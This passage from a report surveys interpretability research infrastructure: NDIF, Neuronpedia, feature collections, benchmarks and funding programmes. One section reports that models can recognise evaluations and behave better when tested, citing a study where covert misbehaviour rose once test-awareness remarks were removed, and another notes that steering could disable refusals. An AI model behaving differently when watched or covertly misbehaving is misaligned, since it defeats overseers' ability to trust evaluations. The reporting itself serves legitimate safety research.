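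Those four models all came out between July 2024 and January 2025. NDIF's founders wanted to close the gap between the models researchers study and the best ones available, but the service now mostly advertises models about two years old. Users can request others, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also features the newer but much smaller gpt-oss-20B.

NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used its service or NNsight, and users at more than 100 universities and laboratories. This is a good record for a young project. But NNsight also runs on a laboratory's own machines, so the count doesn't show how much of the research depended on the shared GPUs. A funder deciding whether to buy more GPUs would want to know how many hours researchers used the shared ones and how long they waited for access.

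### Depending on Chinese models

Outside researchers who want to study the most capable models they can download often have to use Chinese ones. The three largest models in the vLLM-Lens tests came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and the largest American one was OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 120 billion weights. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, noticed the same pattern in research on reasoning models. OpenAI had released reasoning models earlier, but interpretability researchers concentrated on DeepSeek-R1 because they could examine its internals.

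This makes the field vulnerable to decisions in both Washington and Beijing. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who worries that researchers could lose access to all the Chinese models, which he said would be a "big problem for doing research." People would presumably keep the copies they already downloaded, so basic research could continue for a while. Research on new models would suffer first, along with any public service no longer allowed to host the models.

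Access to open models also can't answer every question about closed ones. One example is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. It might then behave better than in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test 0.8 per cent of the time. Anthropic's analysis of the activations found signs of unspoken suspicion 6.5 per cent of the time. If that analysis is right, an outside tester who could only read the text would have missed most of these cases. Outsiders can't check the analysis because they don't have the activations.

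Apollo Research has a good argument that testing a model's behaviour is no longer enough, though it tests models for AI companies and so would benefit from better access. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed remarks about being tested from the written reasoning of the company's o3 model, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Apollo could do this only because OpenAI let it edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do.

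Outsiders may fall further behind if companies keep their strongest models for themselves or a few partners. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers should make equal access one of their top priorities for the next 6 to 12 months. It focuses mainly on using the best models to do safety work, which requires less from a company than letting outsiders study the models' activations.

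### Running outside code on a closed model

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what kinds of access outside researchers would need to study closed models. Bau, McGrath and colleagues propose a method based on NDIF. A researcher would send an experiment to the company, which would run it inside the model on its own machines and return only the results. They compare this to the web, where visitors can work with the pages a site sends them without seeing the code on its server.

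They also want the US government to keep funding projects like NDIF, provide computing for interpretability research, and set up a group at its standards agency to agree on technical rules. Bau directs NDIF and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, so both would benefit from more interpretability funding. Still, NDIF already runs experiments this way on open models, so the basic method works.

The most obvious risk is that somebody uses the service to steal the weights. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, suggests limiting how much data can leave the service, so that copying a model would take all its users together many months or years. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a limit of one year would allow

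1.56 terabytes ÷ 365 ≈ 4.3 gigabytes a day

for everyone combined. The limit has to cover everyone, because 100 people could otherwise work together and finish 100 times sooner.

Patching experiments would fit easily within 4.3 gigabytes a day, since each can return a single number, but training an SAE on downloaded activations would require far more data. Goodfire's recording of one layer was 21 times the size of Kimi K3's weights and would take 21 years to download under this limit. Researchers would have to train their SAEs on the company's machines, and the company would have to supply the extra computing or let somebody else pay for it.

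A limit on downloads also doesn't protect small secrets. A few numbers could reveal an unusual part of the architecture or a fragment of private training text. NNsight currently makes such leaks harder to avoid, because users need an outline of the model, without its weights, before they can send an experiment. Companies usually keep that outline secret. They could instead offer a short list of standard hook points, as interp-engine and nnterp do, and hide everything between them. Researchers could still do useful work on the residual stream, but they would have to trust the company's description of each point.

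Access to internals could also help people misuse a model. A researcher who can steer it might find a way to switch off its refusals, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that greater transparency may help people exploit weaknesses. To reduce this risk, a company could check who the researchers are, keep a record of their experiments and run the experiments on a separate copy of the model, which would also keep customers' conversations away from researchers' code.

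A large company could afford that copy. Kimi K3 needs at least 20 GPUs just to hold its weights. If each cost $3 an hour, running them all year would cost about $526,000. The company could easily spend more than that on staff to review experiments and answer questions, or lose more in income by not using the GPUs for paying customers. Much of the software already exists. Garçon did a similar job inside Anthropic, and Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a donation request by the library's maintainers, says the new adapters could work with private models too.

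The bigger problem is that companies have little reason to agree. They might gain useful research and some public trust, but would risk embarrassing discoveries and leaks to competitors. Bau, McGrath and colleagues warn that closed AI companies could end up like AOL, which tried to control access to the internet and lost out to companies that made the open web useful. More than a year and a half after that warning, the leading companies still keep the weights of their best models closed.

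Regulators could give companies a stronger reason to grant outsiders access. The EU's code of practice for large AI models already includes activations, where appropriate, in what counts as adequate access for a company's own testers. Apollo Research wants outside testers to get the same access as internal ones unless the company can show that they don't need it. Such a rule would mainly help organisations that companies hire or governments approve. A university group with an unusual idea about how models work would probably still not get access.

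### The closest examples from 2026

No AI company appears to have publicly let independent researchers run their own experiments on the internals of a closed frontier model in 2026. Anthropic came closest, with a pilot that let outsiders study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes projects by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Each group chose its own questions, and Anthropic's software analysed about 250,000 conversations per group without giving the researchers the conversations themselves.

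The pilot worked much like Bau's proposal, except that the private material was users' conversations instead of a model's activations. Anthropic paid for the analysis, and its staff checked every set of results by hand before passing it on. That was practical for three projects, but it would be very slow for a service that handles thousands of short experiments a day. An automatic limit on what leaves the system would have to replace most of the checking. The pilot still shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders choose the questions, as OpenScope lets neuroscientists do.

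Companies can also withdraw access that they give voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, before their release. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations could. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. A university group would have even less influence than a government institute, so a funder should get a company's written commitment before paying for several years of research on its models.

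## What shared data, feature collections and benchmarks does interpretability have?

Several groups publish trained SAEs, often with a label for every feature, so that other researchers don't have to work out what each model's activations mean from scratch. These collections are the nearest thing interpretability has to a brain atlas. They are large, free and easy to use, but tests since 2025 have cast doubt on whether SAE features are the right things to collect.

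### The public collections

Google DeepMind built the largest collection, Gemma Scope 2, for its Gemma 3 models. The models come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, each in a basic version and a version trained for chat. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), the collection has SAEs and transcoders for every layer and sublayer of the models at all five sizes. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses only a few features at a time, but it predicts the output of one part of a layer from that part's input, so it describes a step in the computation.

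Users can choose dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or 1 million features, with roughly 10 to 150 active on each token. A bigger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so no single size is right. In *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of the models, Google DeepMind generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features.

To make the collection, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion weights. The ten Gemma 3 models have about 89 billion weights in total, so the tools for studying them have more than 11 times as many weights as the models. At $20 per terabyte per month, a fairly typical price for cloud storage, an outsider would pay about $2.2 million a month to store 110 petabytes.

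Training may be the cheaper part. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024 for the older Gemma 2 models, took about 6.3 × 10²² operations, a little over a fifth of the computing used for GPT-3. A chip averaging 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 175,000 hours for this, which would cost $210,000 to $350,000 at $1.20 to $2 an hour.

Other collections cover less. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, has millions of features from Llama-3.1-8B, and Alibaba has published Qwen Scope for its Qwen models. Neuronpedia added one middle layer of Qwen Scope for each of three models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights (Lin and Chanin, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Individual researchers have filled some gaps. David Chanin, for instance, has trained SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

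### Neuronpedia, from game to reference work

Neuronpedia brings most of these collections together on one site. Lin started it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. For a while it was also a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of what neurons did. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, reports that players contributed more than 10,000 explanations and that half scored higher than GPT-4's. He closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one research question.

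By March 2025 the site had more than 50 million explanations, too many for people to have written by hand. At one minute each, writing them would have taken about 417 person-years, over 12 times as long as proofreading the fly's brain.

Neuronpedia now offers more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. It covers about 40 models, up from 11 in March 2025. Users can search 50 million features by the meaning of their labels, or enter text and see which features respond most strongly. They can also download the data in bulk or request it from their own programs, which sent up to 100,000 requests a day in 2025. Judging by the Allen Institute's experience with its website, the downloads may well matter more than the web pages.

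### From raw activity to a label

To make a page for a feature, software runs the model on a large set of texts and records where the feature is active. The page shows the passages with the strongest activity and how often the feature is active overall. It also lists the words that the feature makes more likely. For a word *v*, a rough measure of this effect is

*uᵥ* · *d*

where *d* is the feature's direction and *uᵥ* is the list of numbers that the model uses to score *v*. The calculation ignores whatever later layers do, so it works best for features near the end of the model.

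A language model then generates a label from this evidence, and the label depends heavily on which evidence is used. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that an older method had labelled "citation numbers", based mostly on the words on which the feature was active. A newer method also used the words that came next, which were all the number 8, and labelled the feature "say 8".

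Another program can check the label. In the *SAEBench* version (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a language model gets the label and a mix of passages, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random. It predicts which passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 0.84 for one SAE from the first Gemma Scope.

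A label can score well by predicting when a feature is active, even if the feature has no special role in the model. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries with random features did as well on this test as trained SAEs. Neuronpedia also lets users steer with a feature to see what it does. This is a better check, but repeating it 50 million times would be slow.

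### Circuit tracing as a shared library

Feature pages describe features one at a time. Circuit tracing shows how they work together on a particular prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might activate a feature for Texas on the way to "Austin". The software draws this as an attribution graph, with a dot for each active feature and arrows for their effects on each other. In simplified form, the strength of the arrow from feature *i* to feature *j* is

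*Aᵢⱼ* = *aᵢwᵢⱼ*

where *aᵢ* is the activity of feature *i* and *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection between them. The researcher can then turn off the Texas feature and see whether the answer changes. The graph is only a partial explanation, because the transcoders it relies on only approximate the model.

Anthropic developed circuit tracing on its own Claude models, which outsiders can't inspect. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, then wrote a free library that does the same for open-weight models. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the library into the site. The transcoders for Gemma 2 came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project.

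Two weeks after the release, users had made almost 5,000 graphs, though the site could trace only one small model, Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia also published a file format for graphs, based on Anthropic's, and a program that checks whether a file follows it. People could then upload graphs made with other software, and researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI did so.

Later contributors made the circuit-tracer library more general. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses NNsight to access a model's internals. It works with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library once the user writes a short list matching up the names of the model's parts. The user also needs transcoders for that model, which Gemma Scope 2 supplies for Gemma 3. The OpenMOSS team has published a form of circuit tracing that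 covers attention, which the original method left largely unexplained.

Like the fly's wiring map, circuit-tracer grew without an overall plan. It also depended on two companies choosing to give away expensive work.

### Simple methods against SAEs

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests SAE features against prompting as ways to control a model, across hundreds of concepts. Golden Gate Claude had given many people the impression that SAE features were good for this, but its developers had not compared it with asking Claude to talk about the bridge.

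They drew the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the first Gemma Scope and tested two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to detect a concept in a text and to steer the model into including it in its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (*c*), for following the request (*r*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score was

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*)

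and a zero on any of the three made it zero. A model that brought every answer round to the bridge and ignored the question would therefore get nothing.

One of the simple competitors was difference in means. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction:

*d* = mean(*x* with concept) − mean(*x* without concept)

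The table shows average results. Detection is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

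Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs at steering. SAEs did better at detection, where their score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues picked the feature by testing it on examples instead of relying on its label. So the dictionaries often contained a suitable feature, but its label did not identify it correctly. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result, but better selection did not help with steering.

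An SAE might reveal a concept that nobody expected, while difference in means only works for a concept that somebody has already thought of. AxBench doesn't measure this advantage. It is a good reason to use SAEs for exploration, but it doesn't help someone who already knows what to look for.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 and gave SAE research lower priority for practical reasons. According to Chanin, SAEs also did worse than simpler methods in the team's own tests on a safety-relevant task. The team still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that it had deprioritised only "fundamental research on tools like SAEs". A team can reasonably maintain a public resource while doubting the method behind it, because outsiders can't test a method at this scale unless somebody pays for the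 training.

### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because of the feature labels it used. They made new labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They labeled a feature with a tag if it was active in posts with that tag and seldom active in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site and then steered Gemma-2-9B with those features.

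On several of the sites, the SAE features steered about as well as the LoRA method in AxBench. The features still did not match prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a "partial rebuttal". They also describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes steering less useful in a product than in research.

The reply shows that some SAE features steer well, which many people had come to doubt. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts for which they had found the best features, so it doesn't show that researchers can expect to find a feature for any concept they pick. The clearest lesson for a shared resource is that relabelling an old collection may be a better use of money than training a new one, since they got much better results from SAEs that were already public.

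### Benchmarks, and a test of the benchmarks

AxBench covers two uses of interpretability. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares a wider range of methods. In one part, a method has to find the components that a model needs for a task, known as a circuit. For example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researchers replace the activations everywhere outside the circuit and measure

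*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the model's preference for the right answer. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the whole model does.

In the other part, a method has to find where the model keeps a particular piece of information, such as the 1 carried in addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 does not. The researcher copies the part of the activation suspected of holding the carry from the second sum into the first. If it is the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

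SAE features did no better here than ordinary neurons. In Gemma 2, edits meant to swap the position of the right answer in easy science questions worked as predicted in 54 per cent of cases with SAE features and 63 per cent with neurons, averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search did best, at 76 per cent. But Liu and Chen's planted pathways produced misleading results with this same method, so its high score may partly reflect an ability to force the expected answer. MIB can't rule this out, because it scores an edit by whether the model gives that answer.

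MIB keeps some of its test questions private, which makes it harder to tune a method to them. Mueller and colleagues also trained one small model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the methods against it. Neuroscientists similarly test spike-sorting programs on simulated recordings, where the correct answer is known.

Few people have used the benchmark so far. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a competition on it received ten methods from four teams. One useful result was that combining several circuit-finding methods raised one of the main scores for GPT-2 to 2.43, from 1.85 for the benchmark's best all-round method.

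For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and evaluated them with eight measures. Until then, most developers had tried to make SAEs reproduce activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues found that success at this was a poor guide to practical value. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together, reproduced activations slightly less well but was much better at separating concepts.

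One reason is a fault called feature absorption. An SAE might have a feature for words that start with S that activates on only 95 per cent of them, because a more specific feature activates instead on the rest. This makes the description of the activation shorter, which training rewards, but a researcher who trusts the feature's label will miss some of the words.

Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, later tested six of its measures by repeating each on the same SAE, tracking scores during training, and using artificial data for which he knew the correct features. He recommends dropping two. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features can, for example, stop a classifier from using gender to guess someone's profession. It ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained on some settings.

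The remaining measures were better but often too noisy to separate similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only 7 of 34 scores showed a clear difference between them. The most reliable measure used 113 datasets, up from 5 in an earlier version. Developers who chose between similar designs based on a single run may have picked one that scored higher only by chance.

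SAEBench was still worth building. Chanin could find its faults because the code and data were public, and researchers now know which of its scores to ignore. Funders should expect to pay for this kind of checking as well as for the benchmark.

### New methods and old collections

Two of the methods Neuronpedia now features most prominently first appeared on the site in 2026. Natural language autoencoders, which a team at Anthropic released in May, turn an activation directly into text. One model writes a description of the activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. Neuronpedia offers the method for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, at one layer of each model.

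A paragraph of English is much easier to read than a list of features, but Lin and Chanin warn that these models can confabulate, meaning they produce false explanations. A description might also help the second model rebuild the activation without being true in the ordinary sense. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin were still asking for volunteers to design reliable tests that are hard to game.

Lin and Chanin also tried giving the method an SAE feature's direction instead of an activation. It sometimes produced a sensible label, close to the one the usual process had given, at a potentially lower cost. They say they have "no idea why" this works. If the result holds up, the newer method could improve the labels in the older collections.

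The Jacobian lens followed in July. In mathematics, a Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when one of the inputs changes slightly:

*Jᵢⱼ* = ∂*yᵢ*/∂*xⱼ*

The lens's developers present it as a way to reveal a "global workspace" in language models. The term comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many of its parts at once. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced an improved version of the lens in October, three months after the first.

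Gemma Scope 2 was less than a year old by then, and Google had already released Gemma 4. A feature collection can lose value when its model becomes outdated or a better method appears. People still train SAEs for new models, and circuit tracing needs transcoders, so the older approach is still useful. But a funder should probably expect a collection to justify its cost within two or three years.

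### What to standardise now

Researchers still disagree about the basic unit of interpretability. Mueller and colleagues call the question "hotly debated" and designed MIB to accept neurons, SAE features, other directions and more complicated patterns. Chanin cites a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features.

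It would therefore be a mistake to build shared infrastructure around one kind of feature. Neuronpedia, for example, began with neurons, moved on to SAE features and transcoders, and later added the concepts from AxBench and whole paragraphs of text. Lin recalls that the structure of its database was "changing significantly from week to week" before he released the code in 2025. These changes must have frustrated anyone trying to build on it, but a database structure fixed in 2023 would have been designed for neurons in GPT-2.

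Groups can agree on file formats much sooner. Neuronpedia published its format for attribution graphs within weeks of the first release, and other groups could use it immediately without agreeing on how to make a graph. A user can load any SAE in Gemma Scope 2 with two short names, one for the collection and one for the layer and size. Standard hook points, like those in interp-engine, are useful whatever a researcher does with the activations. Neurodata Without Borders leaves much of the data's meaning unspecified, which is a weakness in neuroscience but may be about right for interpretability at this stage.

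Benchmarks should also come early, although the first ones will have faults. Without AxBench, people might have kept assuming that SAEs were good at steering. A benchmark needs version numbers, private questions, simple methods to compare against, and someone with the time to retire measures that prove misleading.

One can reasonably argue for agreeing on a unit sooner. If everyone used the same dictionary, they could compare results feature by feature, as fly researchers do with neurons. Popular collections such as Gemma Scope already allow some of these comparisons, and researchers can use them without treating the features as definitive.

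Changing the unit later is also cheaper than in neuroscience, because anyone with an open-weight model can regenerate its activations if they know the exact model version, texts and hook point. Recording those details costs almost nothing, while storing 110 petabytes of activations for a method that may soon be obsolete would cost millions of dollars a month.

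## Who pays for interpretability's shared tools, and who maintains them?

Nearly all of interpretability's shared tools and collections are free to use, so someone other than the users has to pay for the engineers, storage and GPUs. Most of the public money comes from one large government grant, and charities and AI companies provide much of the rest. The government grant runs for four years, but many other grants last only one or two, and few are meant mainly for upkeep.

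### NDIF's four years

NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million for NDIF, the service that runs researchers' experiments on large open-weight models. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* dates the award from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, an average of $2.25 million a year. NSF is committing the money in stages, starting with $1.6 million and reaching $6.2 million by August 2025. The record shows no renewal, and the award ends in about 17 months.

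The grant pays for GPUs, the NNsight library, and a national training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges. But NDIF also uses DeltaAI, a computing cluster in Illinois that NSF supports separately, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. The $9 million is therefore more than the cost of the software, but probably less than the cost of the whole service.

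If NSF doesn't renew the grant, NNsight could remain in use, because labs can run it on their own machines. The shared GPUs would be harder to replace. Researchers without their own hardware would have to go back to studying small models, the problem NSF paid Northeastern to solve.

David Bau, who directs NDIF, also has philanthropic funding for his laboratory's research. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave the laboratory $562,128 over two years and later another $1,095,017 over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Neither grant was for running a service, but both probably help the tools, since students who use NNsight for their own experiments have a good reason to report and fix its faults.

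### Neuronpedia's very small team

Neuronpedia has had to rely on much smaller grants. Its founder, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors support projects publicly. His first donor there gave $2,500 for three or four weeks of work that the donor thought would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000.

Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* also gives Lin's budget from early 2024. He wanted $250,000 for a year, of which $90,000 would go to taxes. His expected monthly costs were $3,000 to $5,000 for servers and databases, $3,000 for contractors and other help, and $5,000 to $7,000 for his own living expenses. He considered this budget close to the minimum and thought $500,000 would be ideal.

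By 9 February 2024, Lin had spent all his earlier grants and was paying for the site himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and did every job, including programming, fixing bugs, answering requests and looking for the next grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI, then paid for one year, according to Neuronpedia.

Lin later teamed up with two researchers, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, as Decode Research, which also maintains SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs. Tigges has since left. One of Decode's funders wrote on Manifund that Tigges had been the main person with a research background. The funder had already asked David Chanin, the researcher who tested SAEBench, to apply for a grant to join, and funded it in full. This was a good outcome, but it depended on one funder noticing the problem and knowing whom to ask.

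Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Lin as the site's primary contributor. The International Brain Laboratory, by comparison, has about nine engineers for its database and software, which serve a smaller group of laboratories.

Neuronpedia's supporters now include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Anthropic and Manifund. Having several funders makes it less likely that all the money will stop at once, but Lin has to find time to apply to each of them. Small public donations are unlikely to replace them. The team's donation page, *Decode*, lists a single donor, Chanin.

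### Paying for the product but not the upkeep

A grant for one product can leave its maintenance unfunded. Decode applied on Manifund for money to make 40 million feature pages for the first Gemma Scope, and expected to spend all of it on computing. Its engineers would need other money to store the pages and keep them working whenever the rest of the site changed.

A small team also has to choose between upkeep and new features. In early 2025 Decode stopped most new work for two months to clean up and document Neuronpedia's code so that other people could run their own copies. Lin said that joint projects with researchers did not scale well because the team had too little engineering time. Later that year the team went three months without a public update, which it acknowledged was too long.

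Updates have since become more frequent. Neuronpedia's blog lists eight between January and early November 2026, including one in June with more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models and one in November with 8.6 million neurons from nine models. AI coding tools probably help a small team produce these useful additions faster. But someone has to keep each one running, and the team has not grown nearly as quickly.

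Because the code is open, other people could copy the site and its data and carry on if Lin left. They would need money for hosting and time to learn how everything works. Lin thought the biggest risk was that the code might not be documented well enough for outsiders to use.

Other libraries depend on equally few people. The nnterp library has one named author. TransformerLens's maintainers have asked donors on Manifund for bridge funding to cover a gap between larger grants. A researcher choosing a library sees only that it is free and popular, and may not realise that its future could depend on whether one person changes jobs.

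### What companies give away

AI companies supply much of the material that these small teams maintain. In autumn 2026, seven of the nine releases featured on Neuronpedia's front page came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic or participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. A charity would struggle to pay for some of this work, such as Gemma Scope 2.

Companies usually release tools for their own models first, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope and Alibaba with Qwen Scope. This is reasonable, since they know those models best and want people to use them, but it leaves gaps for individual researchers to fill. Chanin produced five of the 35 releases on Neuronpedia's list, and Andy Arditi supplied the SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

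Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, but it now has a larger role in the field's shared tools than any other company. Anthropic and its fellows produced five of the nine featured releases. The company also gives money to Neuronpedia and has invested in Goodfire.

This could make Neuronpedia reluctant to publicise problems with Anthropic's methods, though there is little sign of it so far. Lin and Chanin openly warned that the descriptions from natural language autoencoders can be false. They also host the concepts from AxBench, a test on which SAEs performed poorly. The more practical danger is that Anthropic might change its priorities, in which case Neuronpedia would lose a donor and its main source of new methods at once.

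Goodfire has far more money than any of the public projects. It raised $50 million in its first large investment round, in April 2025, when the company was less than a year old (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). That was more than five times NDIF's entire grant, and Goodfire announced another round in February 2026.

Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025, and its published description of how to record activations from a trillion-weight model could save other engineers weeks of work. But its investors expect a return, and the company said it would spend the $50 million on research and on Ember, a platform that it develops with customers. Since then, its blog has announced partnerships in genetic medicine and materials science. A funder should not assume that the free releases will continue.

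### Grants with a question attached

Charities that fund interpretability usually support research on a particular question. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project in a call that closed on 26 May 2026. Projects could last one to three years, and applicants anywhere in the world could also request computing resources.

All proposals had to be about deception, such as a model giving an answer that it internally represents as false. The call excluded general work on training better SAEs unless applicants also tested whether it helped monitor or steer models. Schmidt Sciences also wanted methods that outperform those that don't need access to the weights. This condition is sensible because prompting, which needs no such access, easily beat SAE features at steering in AxBench.

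The call works less well for shared tools. Its selection criteria include scientific quality, potential impact and cost-effectiveness, but not whether anyone will maintain the result. The maintainers of a general library could apply only by attaching their work to a study of deception. The call also limits overhead to 10 per cent. Universities often pay for shared staff out of overhead, so this makes it harder to support a central team of software engineers.

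Schmidt Sciences describes the call as a pilot and suggests that good results could lead to a much larger investment. A larger programme could set aside some money to maintain software libraries and still focus on deception, since most of its projects would presumably use the same few libraries.

Some charitable grants include shared resources. Open Philanthropy gave $737,000 over two years to Atticus Geiger's Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group. The money supports research, a mentorship programme and free course materials. Course materials also go out of date, and this field changes a lot in two years.

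### AI Forge

The US government may soon pay for much more interpretability research. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a programme on AI interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, cites the plan as the basis for AI Forge, which it announced with NSF in June 2026.

AI Forge begins with a list of research challenges instead of letting scientists choose their topics. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped write the first 15 challenges. Universities then send in short proposals, and the best teams present theirs at a Pitch Day. A governing council picks the winners, and Riverside Research, a nonprofit, signs the contracts.

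Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, told universities in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026) to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. But the first round had a limit of $1.5 million, including overhead, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Computing is funded on top of that. Teams must publish their work under a licence that lets others reuse it freely.

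Several of the rules suit universities better than the people who now maintain those tools. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and each can submit one proposal per round. The lead scientist must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20 per cent of their time on the work. Decode could take part only as a university's partner, with Riverside Research's approval.

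The awards last 12 months, and officials plan to revise the challenges every six months. Frequent revision suits research on models that change so quickly, but it gives maintainers little security. A team could build a good tool with AI Forge money and then have nobody to maintain it in the second year. By contrast, the NIH's award to support Neuropixels users through Open Ephys lasted five years. DARPA hopes that AI companies will eventually invest in the same research, but they are more likely to do so for a product they can use than for a free library that also helps their competitors.

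AI Forge may not do much to open up closed models either. NSF wants to combine academic talent with the companies' models, computing and expertise. But first-round applicants had to estimate how much computing or how many "model credits" they would need. These credits normally give access to a model's answers, not its activations, so interpretability teams may still have to work on open-weight models.

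The programme is too new to judge by its results. In late August the forum had 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results, according to GovSignals. By November the programme had set out challenges for a second round and added a fourth area, on how to verify AI systems' work. But GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* still listed a new schedule as due on 23 October, which had already passed.

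### What Washington was asked for

AI Forge covers part of what interpretability's supporters had wanted from the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a policy fellow, made three main proposals. The government should make interpretability a priority in its national plan for AI research and fund agencies such as DARPA and NSF. It should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to find and fix weaknesses in systems with high-stakes uses. Agencies should also favor AI systems that people can understand when deciding which to buy.

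The first proposal has done best, since DARPA and NSF now have a programme, AI Forge, that lists interpretability among its aims. It is hard to give the memo much of the credit, because Bau and others were asking for similar things. AI Forge uses only one of the many mechanisms in the memo, competitive awards. The others include prizes, tax credits and a promise by agencies to be the first buyers of interpretability platforms. Such a promise would help a company like Goodfire more than a free site like Neuronpedia, which has nothing to sell.

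AI Forge partly fulfils the second proposal by bringing companies, agencies and universities together, although the money goes to university-led teams. It does not cover procurement. The memo's author accepts that a preference for interpretable systems would require a way to rank them, and that this is difficult at present. Researchers have had trouble ranking a few similar SAEs, so a reliable ranking of entire AI systems seems a long way off.

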